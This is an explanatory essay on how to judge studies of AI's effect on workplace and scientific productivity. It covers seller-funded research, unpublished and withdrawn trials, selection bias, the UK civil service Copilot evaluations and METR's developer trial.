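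The largest recent example comes from Google. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. Fifteen of the 18 authors had posts at Google or Google DeepMind, including all three who led the work, and the others came from the research group MIT FutureTech. The study also used data from 15 million interactions with Google's AI model Gemini, and outsiders cannot obtain that data.

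A saving of seven hours would put the average scientist in the survey close to the top 9% of American workers. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations, so part of the saving may be real. But nobody timed the work. Respondents had to imagine how long their week would have taken without AI, and METR's trial showed how far such estimates can be from measured times. Heavy users may also have been more willing to answer.

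The study also reported findings that are unfavourable to a seller. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) emphasised that scientists spend some of the time they save checking the AI's work. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, emphasised that AI helped less in the laboratory. Anyone using the seven hours in a calculation should find out whether respondents had already subtracted the time spent checking. If they had not, and checking takes two hours, the true saving is five hours.

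OpenAI's study of scientists provides weaker evidence on productivity. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. They reported that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 people answered, and the question was about an imagined discovery that would take ten years without AI. People who have signed up for a tool are likely to expect something from it, so the 98% is a poor guide to what other scientists think. It also doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

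### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two employees from the company's economic research team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of these employees, Tom Cunningham, had left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

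OpenAI disputed the account. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander told eWeek that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had already replied to Cunningham internally. In a message WIRED obtained, he said OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as a leading company in the field, should also take responsibility for outcomes and "build the solutions".

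The reporting line matters because it bears on who could stop publication. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, says that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who manages the company's relations with governments and the public. A manager in that job has reasons to care how a finding looks, though an economist can still do honest work under him.

Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that advised on readiness for advanced AI, had made an earlier complaint when he left in October 2024, saying it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up his team and moving its economic research group elsewhere in the company.

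The public evidence suggests that people at OpenAI disagreed over publication, but it doesn't settle who was right. Kwon's message shows that managers discussed the matter. WIRED got Cunningham's words from other people, and Cunningham declined to comment. eWeek's account doesn't identify any study that OpenAI held back, so outsiders can't judge whether the company withheld a sound result or rejected a weak one.

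Since then, OpenAI has published some unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* estimates that 18% of US jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. This counts against the idea that OpenAI publishes only good news about jobs, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI left other results unpublished, which was the complaint.

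OpenAI now also runs an Economic Research Exchange, in which selected researchers carry out their own projects with support from its economists. OpenAI calls this "independent inquiry", but how independent it is depends on who selects the projects and whether OpenAI can ask for changes before publication. In their newsletter post *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economists write that a small team inside an AI laboratory cannot be "the sole source of truth". Outside researchers can only be another source if they have access to the data.

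### The case for studies by sellers

Companies that sell AI tools can collect data that nobody else can. No university could have logged the work of thousands of developers inside Microsoft, or randomly withheld a new tool from half of them. Such a trial works best before most people have the tool, and the seller is the first to know when that is. In 2023, Microsoft ended its own trial early because developers without Copilot had heard about AI coding tools and asked for access.

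Companies that sell AI tools also publish weak results. Butler and colleagues, three of whom worked for Microsoft, invited engineers at a large software company to take part in a three-week trial of Copilot. From a list of 10,000, they ended up with 106 people: 35 who were new to Copilot and received it, 29 who went without it and 42 who already used it. The team compared logs from the trial with those from the previous six weeks and found no significant effect on code changes, pull requests or time spent coding.

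The trial was too small to show that Copilot had no effect. The researchers estimated a 6% chance of detecting an effect on code changes. About a quarter of the people who were supposed to use Copilot never did, and about a quarter of those who were supposed to avoid AI tools tried them. Many participants also spent the three weeks planning or on call and wrote little code.

The engineers' opinions of AI coding tools improved anyway. On a five-point scale, agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 among those who received Copilot, and agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61. The abstract reports the change in opinions but not the lack of change in output. Anyone who sorts studies by their abstracts, as Coupé and Wu did, would probably not record this trial as a null result, although the paper includes the full numbers.

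The academics on these papers have not acted like advocates either. Demirer and Leon Musolff, who worked on the three-company study, later helped show that coding agents raised the number of saved code changes far more than the number of finished releases.

### Testing for a funding effect

Nobody appears to have measured whether seller involvement changes the results of studies on AI and productivity. Coupé and Wu tested whether results varied with several study characteristics, but the funder was not one of them. Other reviewers grade sources by type or warn of bias, but don't estimate how much to adjust the results. *Vibe Coding* puts publications by sellers in its lowest tier of evidence and peer-reviewed papers in its highest, which favours the three-company study even though one of the companies makes the tool. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, warns that GitHub-funded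 studies of Copilot may suffer from sponsorship bias.

A regression could estimate that number. Someone would collect the studies, convert their results to one scale, such as output per hour, and fit

gain = a + b × seller + c × standard error + d × design + unexplained difference

*Seller* is 1 if the company that makes the tool took part in the study and 0 otherwise. *Design* is a set of variables such as whether the study took place in a laboratory or a workplace, whether anyone timed the work, and how old the tool was. The regression includes the standard error because selective publication inflates the results of imprecise studies most. It should give precise studies more weight and should not treat several results from one study as independent evidence. The coefficient *b* is the average difference in results between studies in which the seller did and did not take part, among studies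 of similar design and precision.

The analyst should run the regression both with and without the design variables. A seller can raise a result by choosing an easy task, so a regression that holds the task constant removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. Without the design variables, *b* includes that part, but also differences that don't reflect bias, such as sellers testing newer tools. The true funding effect probably lies between the two estimates.

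A yes-or-no measure of seller involvement is also crude, because every study in the table below would score 1 even though the sellers' roles differed a good deal.

| Study | Authors with a post at, or pay from, the seller | Who ran the trial or survey | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 3 of 4 | The authors | 55.8% less time on one task |
| Cui and colleagues | 2 of 6 | The three companies | 26% more pull requests |
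| Butler and colleagues | 3 of 4 | The authors | No significant change in output |
| Codreanu and colleagues | 15 of 18 | The authors | Nearly 7 hours a week saved, by self-report |
| Liao and colleagues | 3 of 3 | The authors | 98% expect faster discovery |

A regression could describe these differences better with separate variables for who paid for the study, who ran it, who held the data and who could stop publication. A customer's own trial, such as the UK civil service's test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, would then be coded differently from a trial by Microsoft. But estimating more variables takes more studies, and there are already too few. If 15 of Coupé and Wu's 45 studies involved a seller, and results varied between studies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of *b* would be at least 20 × √(1/15 + 1/30), or 6.3 points. If sellers' studies overstated the gain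 by 10 points, the regression would then give a significant result only about a third of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would take about 63 studies of each kind.

A direct experiment would need far fewer studies than the regression. A seller and an outside team could agree on one protocol, register it, and each run it on the same tool with participants drawn at random from the same pool. Any difference beyond chance would then come from how the two teams ran the trial or analysed the data. The experiment could not show how a seller chooses tasks on its own, so a researcher would still need the regression for that.

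## Look for the results that were never published

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI held back its economists' findings, but many trials leave a public record before anyone knows the result. Researchers register a plan, present early figures at a conference or recruit a government department, and the record of that step may survive even if no paper follows. Comparing these records with the published papers gives at least a partial list of unpublished trials.

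Someone who wants to know whether AI assistants help office staff could search five places.

1. *Trial registries.* These are public lists in which researchers describe a trial, ideally before it starts. The American Economic Association (AEA) founded one for randomised trials with the research centre J-PAL in 2013. According to J-PAL's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT Registry*, it covers planned, ongoing, completed and withdrawn trials. The Open Science Framework accepts registrations of any kind of study. EGAP, a research network that used to run its own registry, now sends people to these two.
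2. *Conference programmes and early drafts.* A title on a 2024 programme with no paper since then is worth following up. Early drafts also show whether a result has changed. A database at the Innovation Growth Lab includes an early summary of the Copilot trials, in which developers completed 13% to 22% more pull requests at Microsoft and about 8% to 9% more at Accenture. The later estimates were 27% and 18%. Both sets of figures fit within the wide intervals, so the change doesn't suggest manipulation, but it does show how much the result depended on the method.
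3. *Theses.* Universities usually make doctoral theses public whatever the result, and a student who leaves academia may never turn a disappointing chapter into an article.
4. *Government evaluations.* Departments often publish these on their own websites. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, reports one in which Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no evidence of productivity gains from Microsoft 365 Copilot, although staff liked it.
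5. *The researchers themselves.* Many will answer an email, and the wording of the request affects how much they send.

### What a registry leaves out

*Research Registries* (Abrams, Libgober and List) found that more than 90% of randomised trials in economics were never registered, and that only half of the rest were registered before they began. Fewer than about 5% of trials therefore had a plan on record at the start, and most of those plans were too vague to help much. The estimate dates from 2020, and practice may have improved since.

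A registry is therefore a poor guide to how many trials exist, but it is more useful for following up the trials it contains. Late registration weakens even that use, because a team that registers after seeing its data can list only the outcomes that came out well. Abrams and colleagues suggest banning late registration. In their model, a ban could raise the share of trials on the registry, since researchers could no longer wait for a trial's results before deciding whether to register it.

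Registry entries can also leave out details. Bloom and Moore (2026) registered *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a study of whether AI makes workers better at their jobs or whether gains come from weaker workers leaving. The public entry omits some information about the study's sponsors and partners, which readers have to request.

### What happened to 5,000 registered hypotheses

*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, November 2026) follows 318 trials that researchers registered with the AEA between 2015 and 2017. Two people split each registration into hypotheses. A hypothesis is one comparison on one outcome, such as whether clerks with an AI assistant write more letters per hour than clerks without it. The team then searched for a public result for each of the hypotheses, which numbered just over 5,000, or about 16 per trial.

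Eight to nine years after registration, the average trial had public results for 42% of its hypotheses. Of the 317 trials in the main analysis, 256 had a published or working paper, and these papers covered 52% of the trial's hypotheses on average. About a third of the missing results came from trials with no paper, and the rest were left out of existing papers. Anyone who finds the paper from a registered trial should still compare it with the registration.

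The team then ran a randomised trial on the researchers to see what would get them to report more. The researchers behind 90 of the trials received an encouraging email and a blank results form. For another 88 trials, the team filled in the form before sending it, with each hypothesis and the closest result it could find. For a further 88, it sent the filled-in form and offered 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500. The researchers behind the remaining 51 received nothing.

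The blank form made no detectable difference. The filled-in form, with or without the offer of help, raised the share of hypotheses with public results by 6.2 percentage points (standard error 1.5, 95% interval about 3 to 9). The offer of help added nothing. Six teams used the research assistance, and none took the money. Someone writing to the researchers who ran an unpublished AI trial should therefore name the hypothesis and quote the closest figure they have found. This takes more work than asking whether there is anything else to share.

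### Whether the missing results are the null ones

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that about 64% of the public results were null, compared with 68% of the newly reported ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. If researchers mainly hid null results, nulls would be a minority of the public results and more common among the newly reported ones. The team concluded that under-reporting is "more complex than a simple reluctance to report nulls".

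The reasons that researchers gave for missing results support this. They explained 653 missing hypotheses from 48 trials.

| Reason | Share of explained hypotheses |
|---|---|
| The intervention failed or never took place | 18% |
| The intervention took place, but nobody collected the data | 31% |
| The data were bad | 6% |
| The researchers had data but had not analysed them | 20% |
| The researchers had data, but too few to detect an effect | 19% |
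| The researchers and the team disagreed | 5% |

For about half of these hypotheses, no result ever existed. Missing results bias an average only if they exist and differ from the public ones:

bias = share missing × (average of public results − average of missing results)

Suppose 58% of the results from trials of an AI assistant are missing and the public ones average a 20% gain. If the missing results also average 20%, the public average is correct. If they average 10%, it is 5.8 percentage points too high. Readers cannot tell which case applies from the share of missing results alone.

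The recovered results are only a weak test of what remains hidden. They cover 221 hypotheses from 27 trials, and only a quarter of these had no public result before. Another 56% had a public result that was hard to find, and for the rest the team had judged the public result inconsistent with the registration. The filled-in form raised reporting by 2.5 points if we count only results that were not available before. Results that researchers still refuse to release may look different. A team that blames a small sample may also have a null result that it prefers not to show. People who register their trials may also be more open than the majority who don't.

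### How economists judge a null result

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, found that economists think less of studies with null results. They showed 480 researchers from leading economics departments descriptions of invented studies, and randomly varied the main finding. In one description, a grant of $8,000 raised the share of poorer students who finished a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 in both versions. The two results are equally precise, but only the first is statistically significant.

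On average, respondents gave the studies with null results a 14.1-point lower chance of publication, about a quarter less than they gave the other studies. They also rated the null studies lower in quality and importance. Journal editors marked them down about as much as doctoral students did. Telling respondents that experts had predicted a null result did not reduce this penalty, and telling them that experts had predicted a large effect lowered the null study's rated chance of publication by a further 6.3 points. In a second experiment, doctoral students and early-career researchers rated null results as much less precise, although the standard errors were the same. Part of the penalty therefore seems to come from a mistake in statistical reasoning.

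Only 3.4% of those invited took part, and they judged hypothetical papers, so the size of the penalty in real editorial decisions may differ. Still, this experiment and the registry study can both be right. Each invented study had one main result, whereas a real trial with 16 hypotheses can lead with a significant result and put the null ones in later tables, and the registry study would count all of them as public. Selection may therefore have more effect on which results readers notice than on which results become public. That would fit the AI literature, where only two of the 45 abstracts that Coupé and Wu collected reported no significant effect.

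Null results also made up a smaller share of the public results from trials published in the top five economics journals (51%) than from trials in other journals (66%), although the first group had only 31 trials. A reader who relies on leading journals will probably see a more favourable selection of results than one who also reads working papers.

### A complete record of government trials

The best way to measure selective publication is to find an organisation that kept every result. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this for nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. They obtained the results of every trial run since 2015 by two teams that test nudges for American federal and local governments. Of these trials, 87% had never been written up in a paper. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of them with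 26 similar trials published in academic journals.

| | Trials in journals | Government trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 26 | 126 |
| People receiving a typical nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The effects are increases in the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccine. Among the journal papers, more than four times as many had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it. The government trials showed no such jump.

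DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the 7.3-point gap, or about 5.1 points, to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since the academics more often met people face to face and the government teams more often sent letters and emails. In the 2020 version of the paper, they had calculated that publication bias could explain the whole gap. The estimated share depends on the statistical model, although it is above half in both versions.

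Researchers also published the government trials selectively. Significant results were over-represented among the 16 of 126 trials they wrote up, but this caused little bias because the trials were so large.

People who know the published studies can expect effects that are too large. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual figure. People who worked on nudges in practice came much closer, with a median forecast of just under 2 points.

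As far as DellaVigna and Linos could tell, none of the journal trials had been registered beforehand, which may be why they found strong selection against null results and the registry study did not. Most economics trials are also unregistered, so small AI trials may not be as open as the registered ones.

### Counting AI trials without results

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many completed AI trials on the AEA RCT Registry have results. The registry listed 12,024 trials of all kinds in April 2025. J-PAL posts a copy of the data every month, as its *Announcing the AEA RCT Registry’s new metadata repository* explains, so a small team could make the count in five steps.

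1. Search the entries for terms such as "generative AI", "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model". Keep trials in which people do work and researchers measure their output, time or quality.
2. Keep trials whose planned end date is at least two years ago, to give researchers time to write up.
3. Look for a result for each registered hypothesis, including in appendices and early drafts.
4. Send the researchers a filled-in form about whatever is still missing.
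5. Report three figures: the share of hypotheses with a result, the share with an explanation, and the share with neither.

Without the second step, you would count recent trials as hidden ones. For example, researchers at Stanford University finished *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, with employees of an Indian IT company, in August 2026. The lack of a paper a few months later is not evidence that the results were hidden.

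The registry's fields are also unreliable. The entry for the Copilot trials of Cui and colleagues has no link to a paper, although Management Science has published one. Anyone who relied on that field would wrongly count one of the best-known trials of AI at work as unpublished. A trial may also be further along than its entry suggests. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance*, Wu and Xu (2025) planned to encourage about a third of some 500 sales staff at a Chinese education company to use a ChatGPT-based tool, and to finish by August 2025. The entry dates from April 2025 and still describes the trial as "in development". Someone would have to email the researchers to find out whether the company cancelled the trial, they are still analysing it, or they forgot to update the page.

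Some trials depend on a company's continued cooperation. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered *Creating AI Coworkers*, an experiment in which a consulting firm gives half of its participating employees credit for the AI agents they train. The firm runs the experiment and has agreed to share the data. If it later declined to share them, the registry entry might be the only public sign that the experiment took place.

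Even a careful count would be imprecise. If 60 trials qualified and 25 had results, the share would be 42%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 54%. The count would also miss tests that companies run internally and never register.

### The paper that MIT disowned

The search should also catch papers that have since been withdrawn, such as *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). The paper described a large American company's randomized introduction of an AI tool for discovering materials among 1,018 scientists. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work.

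Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at MIT, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, supported the work. The paper spread before any journal had accepted it. In November 2024, the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, reports that Toner-Rodgers presented the paper that month at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar and that it also came up in congressional testimony. Nature and the Wall Street Journal later covered the paper.

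In January 2025, the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper. He wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. The two professors took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in February. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists reports by the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank that cited the paper on 27 March and 1 April, while the review was still confidential.

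On 16 May, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint repository arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, because Toner-Rodgers had not done so himself. Corning and 3M, two materials companies that employ many scientists, told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data. In a message to other students, Toner-Rodgers admitted faking an agreement to use the data but maintained that the data came from a real company. MIT has not published its review.

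Comparing the paper's drafts would have raised questions earlier. Dugan and Lahart found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft, and that the share of idea generation done by AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. Researchers do correct such figures for innocent reasons, but a drop of nearly half in the number of teams needs an explanation.

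Readers can take four precautions against using withdrawn work.

- Open the newest version of a preprint, because copies of older versions may carry no warning. The economics index IDEAS still shows Toner-Rodgers's abstract and describes the paper as "revised May 2025", which looks like an ordinary update.
- Search for the title together with "withdrawn" or "retracted", and check the website of the author's university. MIT's statement is on its economics department's site.
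- Check where a second-hand figure came from. A report that cited the 44% in April 2025 may never have been corrected.
- Recalculate any average without the paper. Dropping a 44% gain from 20 studies that average 33% lowers the average by only 0.6 points, but dropping it from four studies with the same average lowers it by 3.7. The withdrawn paper therefore does most damage in a small literature, such as the one on AI and scientists.

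## Check who took part in a trial and who refused

A paper that passes those checks can still describe an unusual group of people. Managers decide whether their company takes part in a trial, staff decide whether to join, and in some trials staff also choose which tasks to submit. Researchers randomize only after these choices, so random assignment can't correct for the absence of people who stayed out.

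### Which way the bias runs

A trial estimates the average gain among the people who entered it. If some people were more likely to enter than others, the estimate differs from the average over everyone by

error = covariance of the chance of entering and the gain ÷ average chance of entering

The covariance is positive when people who gain more from AI are more likely to enter the trial, and negative when they are less likely to. The formula comes from weighting each person's gain by their chance of entering.

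Suppose an AI assistant saves half of the insurer's staff 30% of their time and the other half 10%, so the average saving is 20%. If joining the trial is the only way to get the assistant, perhaps 80% of the first group and 40% of the second will volunteer. The trial then measures an average saving of (80 × 30% + 40 × 10%) ÷ 120, or 23.3%. Now suppose that everyone already has the assistant, and joining means writing half their letters without it. The people who save the most time with the assistant would lose the most by joining, so perhaps only 40% of them join, along with 80% of the others. The trial now measures 16.7%. The staff and the tool are the same in both cases, but the first estimate is 3.3 percentage points too high and the second is too low by the same amount.

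To find the direction, a reader should therefore ask what somebody gained or gave up by entering.

| Choice | The trial overstates the gain if | The trial understates the gain if |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites agree | The organisations with most to gain sign up first | The first to sign up already have good tools and little left to gain |
| Which people join | Joining is the only way to get the tool | Joining means giving the tool up for part of the work |
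| Which tasks they submit | Staff record only the work they chose to do with AI | Staff hold back the work they would hate to do without AI |

The size of the error depends on how many people stayed away and how much their gains would differ from the participants'. A good paper reports how many people the researchers approached, how many joined and how many finished. The gains of those who stayed away usually have to be guessed.

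### Which sites agree to a trial

Measuring site selection requires many trials of the same product in different places, which is rare in any field. The best example is *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015), which studied 111 randomised trials that the company Opower ran with 58 American electricity suppliers. Opower posted letters to households with energy-saving tips and a comparison with their neighbours' use. The trials covered 8.6 million households.

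Allcott used data from 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. Even after adjusting for measured differences between households, the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. That error is between a fifth and a third of the roughly 2% savings the press had reported from the early sites. The ten trials were large and properly randomised, and their results agreed, but this did not prevent the error.

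Allcott traced the error to three causes. Suppliers began with the customers who used the most electricity, who also cut back the most. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Suppliers owned by investors mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less. Only the first involved picking people who were likely to respond, and all three decisions were reasonable. A company makes the same kind of choice when it gives an AI assistant first to the team that writes the most letters. The trial on that team may be sound, but the gain will probably shrink when the rest of the company gets the assistant.

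Allcott also describes a more serious case from medicine. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on the artery in the neck, and admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of it and low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials succeeded, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part. Similarly, trials of AI that include careful training could mislead a company that plans only to hand out licences.

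Site selection can also lead trials to understate the gains available elsewhere. Allcott points out that an organisation willing to test new ideas may already have adopted many good ones, which leaves less for the next one to improve. A software company that has automated its testing, for example, might gain less from a coding assistant than one that has not. Trials from elsewhere are still useful. In the Opower data, randomised trials at other sites were a better guide than non-randomised estimates from the same site.

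### The Copilot trial in the British civil service

Between 30 September and 31 December 2024, twelve British public bodies shared 20,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). Two of the twelve also published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that Copilot raised productivity (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). The Department for Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day (*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, 2026).

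| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who got them | Varied by department | About 70% volunteers, 30% drawn at random | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues |
| Share who answered | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Comparison group | None | None for the main figures | 2,535 staff without licences, 27% of those invited |
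| Measure | One survey question about minutes saved a day | A one-week diary of every use | Time spent each day on eight tasks, by survey |
| Result | 26 minutes a day | Savings on most kinds of task, no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes a day |

The 26-minute figure comes from a question users answered near the end of the trial. They picked a time band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service averaged the 7,115 answers, using the midpoint of each band except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes.

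The people who answered were more enthusiastic about Copilot than licence holders in general. Only 2% had never used it, whereas about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, according to Microsoft's usage data. If the 64% who did not answer saved no time, the average saving across all licences falls from 26 minutes to 9. If they saved half as much as those who did, it falls to about 18. There was no comparison group, so the figure depends entirely on users' own estimates of how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

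### What the random licences could have shown

The trade department's trial had the most promising design, because the department drew about 300 of its licence holders at random from its staff. A random draw includes people who would never have volunteered. Comparing the savings of the randomly chosen staff with those of the volunteers would have shown how much participant selection matters.

Few participants sent in a diary. The department received 312 diaries and had consent to analyse 300 of them. Volunteers wrote 82% of those 300, or about 246, which is equivalent to 35% of the volunteers. People drawn at random wrote about 54, equivalent to 18% of their group. About two-thirds of the volunteers returned nothing, even though they had to agree to take part in the evaluation before they could have a licence.

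The department found that the volunteers and the randomly chosen staff were equally satisfied with Copilot, so it treated the diaries as representative of its staff. This is weak evidence, because the randomly chosen people who filled in a diary were probably the most interested of their group, and the other 82% may not have been as satisfied. The department published the time savings by type of task, but did not separate the volunteers from the randomly chosen staff.

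The department was more careful about which tasks to count. People sometimes used Copilot for work they would not otherwise have done, or threw away what it produced, and the department counted the time spent on such tasks as a loss. This adjustment turned an average saving of 1.5 hours per image-generation task into a loss of half an hour. It cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, but the saving on drafting documents only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Surveys that ask users for a total seldom make this correction, so their totals tend to include time saved on work that nobody needed.

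The department also watched eleven people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes, against 42 for the others, and got better marks. On a spreadsheet analysis, Copilot users were slower (25 minutes against 21) and did worse, although the diaries had shown a time saving on data analysis. Each group had only two or three people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

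The department found no robust evidence that time saved with Copilot led to higher productivity, but added that this was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on the question. Headlines tended to treat the result as a finding that Copilot does not raise productivity. Some of the evidence came from six colleagues without licences, who had not noticed the pilot's participants getting more done. The department also warned that its results are not comparable with those of other departments, which used different methods. Its finding does not contradict the 26 minutes, because staff can save time on individual tasks without their department producing more.

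### How 10 minutes became 19

The pensions department was the only one of the three to survey a large comparison group. But it gave its Copilot licences only to volunteers and nominees in central offices, mostly first come, first served. Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public, got none. The result is at best an estimate for office staff who wanted Copilot.

Comparing licence holders with other staff gave a saving of 10 minutes, with a 95% interval of 7 to 12. Adjusting for grade, age, gender, job and health barely changed it, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 22. The department suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks anyway, for instance because they enjoy searching for information or polishing emails. If so, a plain comparison would understate the time Copilot saves, because its users would have taken longer than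 their colleagues without it.

That is plausible, and enthusiasts do not always inflate a result. But the department measured interest by asking people, after months of use, how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot. If satisfied users remembered more interest than they had felt, the adjustment overstates Copilot's effect. The department acknowledges that using the tool may have affected the answers. A survey before the trial would have avoided the problem. Without one, 10 and 19 minutes are both defensible, and the choice between them matters more than the margin of error the department gives for either.

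The meaning of the 19 minutes is also unclear. The department estimated the daily saving on each of eight tasks, from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. The eight estimates average 19 minutes, so that figure is the daily saving on one typical task. Together they add up to 155 minutes, about a third of a working day. Some of the tasks overlap, but a total anywhere near that is hard to believe.

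When the department asked users how much time Copilot saved them in a day, 30% said more than an hour, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Scored the same way as the cross-government survey, those answers average about 37 minutes. The department's data therefore yield three estimates, 19, 37 and 155 minutes a day, which suggests that the comparison between users and non-users picked up differences other than Copilot use.

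### The evaluations that reached the public

The 26-minute figure appeared first, in June 2025. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) announced the trade department's evaluation on its blog in September, and the pensions department published its own in January 2026. The pensions department's review of earlier government evaluations of Copilot named only the other two. The remaining ten bodies, which include the tax authority, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, may therefore have published nothing separate, although the review may be incomplete. The Government Digital Service mentions that some departments collected and analysed more data. Anyone could request their findings under freedom of information law.

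Microsoft promoted the two results that reported minutes saved. Its British news site carries a copy of the Government Digital Service's report. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, quotes Darren Hardman, chief executive of Microsoft UK and Ireland, on the pensions department's result: "Copilot turns minutes saved into impact delivered". None of the three evaluations measured whether the minutes saved led to any impact. The Government Digital Service could not establish how users spent the time they saved, and the pensions department relied on users' own accounts.

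### Who took part in METR's first trial

Selection probably worked in the opposite direction in METR's trials, because the programmers had to give up a tool for about half of their tasks, whereas the civil servants who volunteered got a new one.

Becker and colleagues found in early 2025 that tasks took 19% longer with AI, but they recruited from a narrow group. They paid $150 an hour to regular contributors to large, popular open-source projects. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. They found signs that the large codebases and the developers' familiarity with them both worked against AI. Developers reported that the tools made more mistakes in large, complicated code, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Programmers working on small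 new projects or in unfamiliar code would probably have benefited more from AI, and Becker and colleagues warn readers not to generalise to them.

The team asked developers to break their work into pieces of two hours or less, and one said the tasks came "from the small end" of what he normally did. AI and experts both tend to do better on small, well-defined tasks, so the team could not tell which way this selection biased the result.

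Developers could also abandon a task after learning whether they could use AI. If they gave up on hard tasks when they couldn't use it, only easy ones would remain in that group, which might have produced a false slowdown. They left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. Developers who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI, so unfinished tasks don't explain the slowdown.

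Becker and colleagues suspected that heavy users of AI might have declined to take part. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant told them afterwards that he was unlikely to take part again, because he did not want to work without AI on half of his tasks. The sample also had too few experienced users to show how much they gain from AI. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, the AI code editor that most participants used, and he was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told the team he had misreported his experience and had more than 100 hours. Including him moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

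### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers wrongly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but they were not bad at judging time in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. Outsiders who had read a detailed description of the trial also misjudged the effect of AI. Economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

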